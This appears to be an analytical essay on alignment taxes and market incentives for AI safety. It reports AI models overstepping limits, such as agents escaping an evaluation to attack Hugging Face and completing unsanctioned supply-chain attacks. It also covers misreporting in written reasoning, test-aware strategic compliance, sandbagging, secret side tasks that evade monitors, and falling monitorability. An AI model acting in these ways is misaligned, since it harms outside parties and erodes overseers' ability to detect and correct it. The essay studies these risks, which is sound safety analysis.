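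A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It may also work in ways that users find hard to follow. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and check it less often, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic estimates risk by asking how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. For a given opportunity,

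$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Better alignment makes a model less likely to attempt harm, but greater skill can make an attempt more likely to succeed. If a model attempts harm half as often but each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by 50%. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it had also improved its monitoring.

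One of Anthropic's tests suggests that a model can behave well on average but worse in a rare situation. The researchers gave each model a partly completed task in which it appeared to have already begun undermining safety research, then checked whether it continued. Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning also misrepresented its actions much more often than Opus 4.6's did.

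Outside tests give some support to Anthropic's claim about alignment. AISI measured how often five models broke the rules on cybersecurity problems instead of solving them as intended. Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8% of runs, as The Decoder reported. The others cheated in 9.1% to 14.1%.

However, real harm can be concentrated in very few runs. AISI ran another cybersecurity test 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted. This was a single challenge, so it can't establish how the models compare in general, but it does show that AISI could have learned little about these actions from a low average cheating rate.

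### When a lower failure rate means more harm

The mountain guide's problem becomes clearer with numbers. Expected harm is

$$\text{number of actions} \times \text{failures per action} \times \text{harm per failure}.$$

In this invented example, a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one. People use it for 20 times as many actions, and each failure does five times as much harm because the model has more access.

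| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 million | 20 million |
| Failures per 1,000 actions | 10 | 1 |
| Total failures | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 5 units |
| Expected harm | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |

Each user sees a far more reliable product, but total harm rises tenfold. To keep harm at its old level, the developer would have to cut failures to 1 in 10,000 actions.

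As with the alignment tax, whether the safety work itself helped depends on the baseline. If the new model had taken the same 20 million actions at the old failure rate, it would have caused 1 million units of harm. Against that baseline, the safety work prevented 90% of the harm. But people might have trusted such an unreliable model with only 1 million actions, in which case it would have caused 50,000 units of harm, half as much as the safer model did.

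The total also doesn't show which kinds of failure remain. Suppose that 10 of the old model's 10,000 failures were serious, and that safety training removed only minor ones. The new model would then have 200 serious failures, because it takes 20 times as many actions. Its overall failure rate would still have fallen by 90%, and any test dominated by minor failures would show a large improvement.

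The safety gain still has value. Many of the new model's actions presumably do some good, and society might accept 100,000 units of ordinary harm in exchange. But catastrophic failures are hard to reverse, so a developer can't offset them by serving many other customers well.

### GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most kinds of work. OpenAI also reports that it handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. These results are consistent with a negative tax on everyday safety, but the two models differ in pre-training and much else, so comparing them can't show how the alignment work affected Astra's capabilities.

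OpenAI's best-known evidence comes from a test it built after a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the test, models tried to find a hidden string of characters in hacking problems that were very hard or impossible. The researchers placed a second copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that the models had no permission to attack. According to the announcement, Sol attacked that infrastructure in 48% of runs and Astra never did.

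OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of those cases, so it usually accepted failure rather than cheat. OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards for the test. It cautions that two planted targets provide limited evidence about other tasks.

The table compares the two models on this test and six others.

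| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on forbidden systems during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round warnings in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful side effects in realistic office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misconduct flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
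| False data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed attacks on outside software in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the tests of reviewers' refusals and office warnings after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on them. The research task came from Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

To simulate coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with each model. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, although it was flagged less often overall. If these rates hold and Astra does more than about 2.1 times as much work as Sol did, it will receive more serious flags in total.

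### AISI's simulated attacks

Only the last row of the table shows Astra doing worse. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether models attacked the suppliers of outside software. Everything was fictional, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

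Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which its predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. A reviewer who counted these requests would have rated Astra the most considerate of the three. But when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI reports that in an early round of the same evaluation, Astra carried out the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A careful customer could therefore prevent most of these attacks with clear instructions. But catastrophic failures may well begin in situations that nobody thought to rule out.

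Greater skill probably explains part of the increase, because the headline figure counts only completed attacks and excludes failed attempts by weaker models. According to AISI, Astra also attempted unsanctioned activity more often. An increase due to skill still matters for catastrophic risk, because a successful attack is worse than a failed one.

Ordinary cheating rates would not have predicted these results. In AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 and Sol cheated at almost the same rate (11.4% and 12.6% of runs), yet in the simulation Sol completed supply-chain attacks and GPT-5.5 completed none. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this difference if minor and severe misconduct had partly different causes.

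Astra can also do more damage than Sol when it misbehaves. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route through them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also succeeded every time, and the typical cost fell from $429 to $168. The network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so real companies may be harder to break into. Even so, the difference between Astra and Sol is large.

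### How OpenAI and its critics interpret the results

Astra's measured behaviour improved, but it became harder to monitor. Its chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct, and it had more control over what it wrote there. AISI also found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times as long as the problems Sol could solve this way. Developers who hoped to keep models monitorable by using extra computation, known as a monitorability tax, may find that a more capable model simply needs less visible reasoning.

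OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against misconduct and monitoring as an additional layer. It notes that the worst monitoring results come mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. Astra still seems unable to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so the danger may be limited to tasks that require little reasoning. On balance, OpenAI judged that a model that breaks fewer rules but is harder to monitor was safe enough to release. It also warned that if monitorability kept falling at this rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct.

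Critics think OpenAI relied on evidence that had just become less trustworthy. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the release irresponsible, arguing that a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" about the trend because monitorability was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute.

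Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, worried when particular misbehaviours suddenly fell to nearly zero. To him it looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing specific problems and leaving the underlying drives alone. His worry is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the alignment they are meant to represent remains uncertain. It also cautions that a symptom alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

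OpenAI has a partial answer to Greenblatt. Its researchers say they didn't build any training tasks to imitate the test with forbidden systems, although they did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. If so, Astra generalised from other tasks to this test, which is more than correcting bad behaviours one at a time would achieve.

But the improvement was not consistent across settings. Forbidden attacks fell to zero in the test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while serious flags in ordinary coding work only halved, and attacks in AISI's simulation increased. Astra's training most likely generalised to some unfamiliar situations and not to others. A developer who knew only Astra's results on OpenAI's own tests would have been too optimistic.

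### Passing tests for strategic reasons

A model could also behave well because it expects people to correct or retrain it if it doesn't. Such strategic compliance would be hard to distinguish from alignment. The model would answer politely, follow instructions, admit uncertainty and write clear reasoning because these help it remain in use. It would pass every usability test for as long as good behaviour served its purposes. No one has shown that a current commercial model consistently complies for strategic reasons.

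A model could mislead testers without a long-term plan to do so if it has learned that certain situations are tests and that tests reward caution. In Apollo's evaluation, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high effort and 50.6% at the highest effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

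A calculation shows why some tests can't settle the matter. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is complying strategically. An aligned model would certainly pass a particular test. If a strategic one would certainly pass too, the result tells the developer nothing and the chance stays at 1%. If a strategic model would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to

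$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Ten such passes would lower it to about 0.001% if the tests were independent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so ten similar tests may provide little more evidence than one. A thousand satisfied customers may provide no further evidence.

Awareness of testing can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it might attack only when it correctly believes that nobody will get hurt. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the results. But a model that is harmless only when it correctly judges whether its targets are real isn't safe. In earlier incidents, models from other developers attacked real targets after wrongly deciding that part of an environment was simulated.

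Useful evidence against strategic compliance has to come from situations where a strategic model would probably be detected. Anthropic looks for some of it in earlier models. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors lacked the skill to hide a coherent bad aim across a huge number of conversations, including high-stakes ones, so one would have left warning signs. Anthropic saw none, and it trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. But it gives this argument less weight than before, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large.

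Anthropic also tested secrecy directly by giving Mythos Preview a secret task to carry out alongside its main one and checking whether a monitor noticed. In one set of these tests, the model completed the secret task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. A low rate suggests that the model would struggle to conceal a complicated plan, but it is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test and do badly on purpose, which Anthropic could not rule out.

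In a further experiment, Anthropic checked for hidden messages in the model's reasoning by replacing it with a paraphrase. The model still solved mathematics problems just as well. If it had relied on a private code in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have destroyed the code and lowered its score.

Developers can protect such evidence by keeping some checks out of training, so that the model can't simply learn to pass them. Anthropic avoids training directly against its audits and monitors, but a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring program in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how the model writes its reasoning.

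When OpenAI counted only the coding tasks in which neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's better behaviour wasn't just a response to tests it had openly recognised. But Astra may have suspected other tests without writing it down, and it can do more without writing out its reasoning than any earlier OpenAI model.

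The loss of monitorability matters most for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. OpenAI is somewhat reassured that complex misconduct still seems to require visible reasoning, but Anthropic notes that subtle sandbagging may need very little reasoning. A model that deliberately did mediocre safety research could look, from its actions alone, like one that had made honest mistakes. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, has said he is very worried that Astra already does this on safety tasks it doesn't like. AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its tests of Astra, though the model may have recognised that those were simulations too. OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor a model's internal activity, which might reveal deliberate underperformance even if the model writes nothing about it.

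## Whether customers and competition pay for enough safety

Every safeguard against rare failures costs money, including monitoring a model's internal activity. AE Studio's second premise is that developers adopt good safety techniques voluntarily. How many safeguards they adopt depends on what the next one would earn or cost them, which can differ greatly from what all their safety work has earned so far.

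### Average and marginal tax

In an invented example, a company's product is worth

$$V(s) = 100 + 12s - 2s^2$$

to the company, where $s$ is the amount of safety effort. The term $12s$ is what customers will pay for a more dependable product. The term $-2s^2$ covers expense, delay and refused requests, which grow faster as the company does more. Each unit of effort also spares outsiders, who neither make nor buy the product, 8 in harm.

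| Safety effort | Value to the company | Harm spared to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 8 | 118 |
| 2 | 116 | 16 | 132 |
| 3 | 118 | 24 | 142 |
| 4 | 116 | 32 | 148 |
| 5 | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| 6 | 100 | 48 | 148 |

The company does best by stopping at 3 units of safety work, but the total value to the company and outsiders is highest at 5. At 5 units the product is still worth 110 to the company, compared with 100 if it did no safety work, so the tax on the whole programme is −10. But the last two units cost the company 8, so it won't do them, even though they would spare outsiders 16.

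The company will do the first three units anyway, so showing that they are profitable changes nothing. The disagreement is about the other two. The table is consistent with both sides of an exchange about *The case for a negative alignment tax*. One commenter would leave the profitable part out of the definition of an alignment tax, and so would still say there was a tax if 90% of alignment methods increased capabilities cost-effectively and 10% did not. AE Studio replied that it was only claiming that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities.

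AE Studio also hopes that better techniques will shift the trade-off. Suppose a new method makes safety more attractive to customers, so that $12s$ becomes $16s$. The company raises its safety level to 4 units, but the best level for everyone also rises, to 6. The gap is still two units because customers are no more willing than before to pay to prevent harm to outsiders.

More powerful models could widen the gap. If each unit of safety prevented 16 in harm to outsiders instead of 8, the best level under the original formula would be 7 units. The product would be worth only 86 to the company at that level, so the tax on the whole programme would be positive even though the customers had not changed.

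### The case that buyers reward safety

Anthropic's founders say that customers reward safety. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, argues this in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The Stanford Daily reports that when a moderator at Stanford's business school asked her whether safety conflicted with revenue, she answered that most businesses don't want unsafe models, and that it is "really good for business to be safe".

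Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*) that there were "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses. A business suffers if users can trick its chatbot into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure than competing models.

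Anthropic's sales were growing quickly at the time. It reported more than 300,000 business customers, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in twelve months. According to figures the companies gave investors, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from businesses that build on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI, a much larger company.

Dario Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. Consumer companies tend to depend on advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in GPT-4o supports his point, since the flattery pleased users in the short term but would be of little use to a company that buys a model to check contracts.

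In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. It did so because, in internal tests, the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. Few businesses would want to give such an agent access to their files, so shelving it seems to have been the commercial decision as well as the safe one.

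But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another incident could have cost it far more than the sales of one model. OpenAI evidently thought releasing the model would be worse than shelving it, but we can't tell from the decision how much of the expected damage would have come from lost customers. The delay may also have been short, because AISI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

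### Separating safety from quality in sales

Anthropic's sales are weak evidence that customers pay for safety, because the customers may have been buying a better model. Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers largely by outperforming its rivals at work those customers care about, especially coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because of the code it wrote. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office tasks because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

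Anthropic's executives say that reliability and safety are almost inseparable. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, meaning that it does what they ask and rarely makes things up. Jha and colleagues call this kind of alignment Task Reliability. Customers clearly pay for it, but they would do so even if no one called it safety.

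More recent figures suggest that the quality of a company's models strongly affects its sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz analyses the document Anthropic filed in October before its planned sale of shares. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. If Anthropic's reputation for safety stayed about the same then, quality probably explains more of the change in sales than safety does. But this is only one quarter, and seasonal demand or customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model could also explain the slowdown.

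A company could test this properly by selling the same model with stronger or weaker safeguards at different prices. The nearest thing to such a test involves open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" copies, which people have altered to remove the training to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told the publication that this doesn't make a model more capable, though the model will then answer questions it used to refuse.

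Many abliterated models, which have been modified to stop refusing requests, are available, so some users want a less safe version of the same product. These users may be few, and they are probably not the banks and hospitals that Anthropic sells to. A fraudster would pay to remove the same refusals that a bank might pay extra for to protect its reputation. Daniela Amodei's claim about most businesses can be true even if it doesn't apply to the users who pose the greatest danger.

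Buyers also find some kinds of safety hard to check. A bank can test whether Claude follows instructions, but it can't easily test whether Claude would try to escape human control, so it has to rely on Anthropic's reputation. Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's public warnings about AI have worked mainly on engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors. Some of these people know the subject well, but they see much less of a model's behaviour than its developer does. A developer could therefore spend less on safeguards that customers can't see and lose few customers.

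### Safeguards that cost money

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives an early example of safety that may have lost a company customers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. Anthropic's sales are weak evidence for the same reason, so neither case settles how much customers value safety.

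OpenAI's spending on monitoring is more direct evidence of cost. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) described a new monitoring system for the company's research. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

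OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI has since added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It has not published a percentage for customers. If the figure were also 20% for them, and compute made up half the cost of serving them, monitoring would raise the total cost by 10%. Leike thought a tax of that size might already be prohibitive in a competitive market.

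OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For businesses that connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI expected more of these delays and interruptions at launch than it ultimately wants.

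The monitoring also gives OpenAI a financial reason to improve alignment. OpenAI wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger these safeguards. If it could prove that a model was that reliable, it might monitor less and save much of the 20%. But it might also be tempted to monitor less if a model only seemed reliable, so the saving rewards real alignment only if OpenAI can tell whether a model is actually aligned.

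Competition also affects how developers design models. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and that it would become normal, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Price competition already gives developers a reason to shorten a model's reasoning, and it would favour this cheaper design too.

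### Delays and a withdrawn promise

OpenAI made larger sacrifices after the Hugging Face attack. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also stopped many research jobs until they could run in more secure environments, and prioritized safety research when moving them. OpenAI says meeting the new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

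A company's lead gives some idea of how much a delay matters. Mozilla estimated in a September report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors in capability. If the two-week pause had delayed OpenAI's progress by the full two weeks, it would have shrunk that lead by about a ninth. The actual loss was probably different, because some work continued during the pause and other work stopped for longer.

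These delays show that a company will sometimes voluntarily accept delays for safety. They also show that OpenAI had previously done less than it later thought necessary. Before the attack, it did not monitor all training and inference in which models used tools, and Fortune (2026) reports that it learned of the attack a week late. In terms of the invented example, OpenAI may have been below even the 3 units that would have served its own interests. OpenAI corrected its judgement after the attack, but a company can't count on a similar warning before a catastrophe.

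Customers who want a safe model may still buy from whichever company has one ready. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic held Claude back for safety testing in 2022 and lost the advantage of being first, and the race to release chatbots began anyway. More recently, the company delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that telling customers they must wait is "uncomfortable".

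In February 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). CIO Dive had earlier quoted him as saying that he didn't see safety as "being in conflict with having the best model." The two statements are compatible if most, but not all, of Anthropic's safety work pays for itself.

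Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that links its safeguards to its models' abilities. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a company loses customers and influence if it pauses while equally capable rivals continue, and the public may be no safer. But if customers were willing to pay enough extra for a developer that paused when necessary, Anthropic could have kept its promise at little financial cost. The new condition suggests that Anthropic did not expect customers to pay that much.

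Anthropic takes a similar position in its October share filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing. It may do so partly because people buying shares want to hear about profits.

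Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety also helps its business, by giving it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively. If its staff think the world is safer when Anthropic leads, they can see almost anything that helps it grow as safety work. They may be right, but that reasoning makes it hard to tell from the company's conduct how much profit it would give up for safety.

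### Whether business will solve the hard problems

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, has asked whether ordinary business incentives will produce progress on hard alignment problems. These include supervising work that people can't evaluate and finding out whether a model behaves well only for strategic reasons.

An optimist can answer that the hard problems are becoming ordinary product problems. A company that lets an agent run its software needs to supervise it for hours, which nobody needed to do with an early chatbot. As customers hand over longer and more important tasks, they lose more when a model cheats or exceeds its permissions, so they should be willing to pay more to prevent it. Kahn notes that businesses already care about alignment and interpretability (the study of how models produce their outputs), two of Anthropic's main research subjects.

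Companies also have a lot to lose from accidents. Anthropic warns in its filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Governments can impose losses too. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, apparently because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor but complied by suspending access for all its customers. Losing its best product, even temporarily, gives a company a strong reason to invest in better safeguards.

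*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* supports a more limited optimism. If researchers find and publicise windfalls, market incentives can spread the solutions that turn out to be profitable, without having to solve the hard problems alone.

A pessimist would answer that many of the hard problems don't yet affect any product. Leike notes that developing a method to align AI systems of any capability would be a one-time cost, but he leaves it out of the cost of aligning current models because today's models can be aligned without it. A company that judges research by next year's sales would not fund such a method. Leike also thinks developers should share progress on alignment freely, which would help everyone but leave the company that paid for the research with little advantage over its competitors.

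Customers have a similar reason to pay too little. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one life would be saved. Suppose an AI developer could reduce everyone's risk by that amount, but only one of the 100,000 was a customer. That customer would pay $100 more for the product, and the developer would receive nothing for protecting the other 99,999.

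Car airbags are an easier case because they protect the people who buy the car. They cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or roughly $1.2 million per life. The government values a life at about $10 million. Using earlier papers by the economist Chad Jones, who now works at Anthropic, the newsletter concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does. If most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, sales are unlikely to fund that spending.

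A company's fear of disaster doesn't fill this gap, because the company can lose no more than it is worth. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would destroy it and do $100 trillion of harm to everyone else. Its expected loss is $1 billion, while everyone else's is $100 billion. If removing the risk cost $5 billion, the company would spend more than it could expect to save, even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost.

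Rivals' accidents weaken the incentive further. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic says in its filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and so hurt Anthropic. This gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful. But it also means that a careless company's competitors bear part of the damage from its mistakes, even if they were careful themselves.

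Meanwhile, companies stand to gain a lot from moving fast. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. They will have to earn that money back while competing with cheaper open-weight models. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said of OpenAI's summer delays that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

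The right answer probably depends on whether a problem causes visible failures before it causes a catastrophe. Agents that exceed their permissions do cause visible failures, and OpenAI spent heavily on preventing them in 2026. Business incentives may well produce good solutions to that problem. But a model that hid an unwanted aim and did excellent work would cause no complaints, lost sales or delayed releases, so a developer would have little commercial reason to look for the aim. Leike thought that if alignment research fell behind capabilities for that reason, developers would have to slow down or pause, and that coordinating this would be very difficult.
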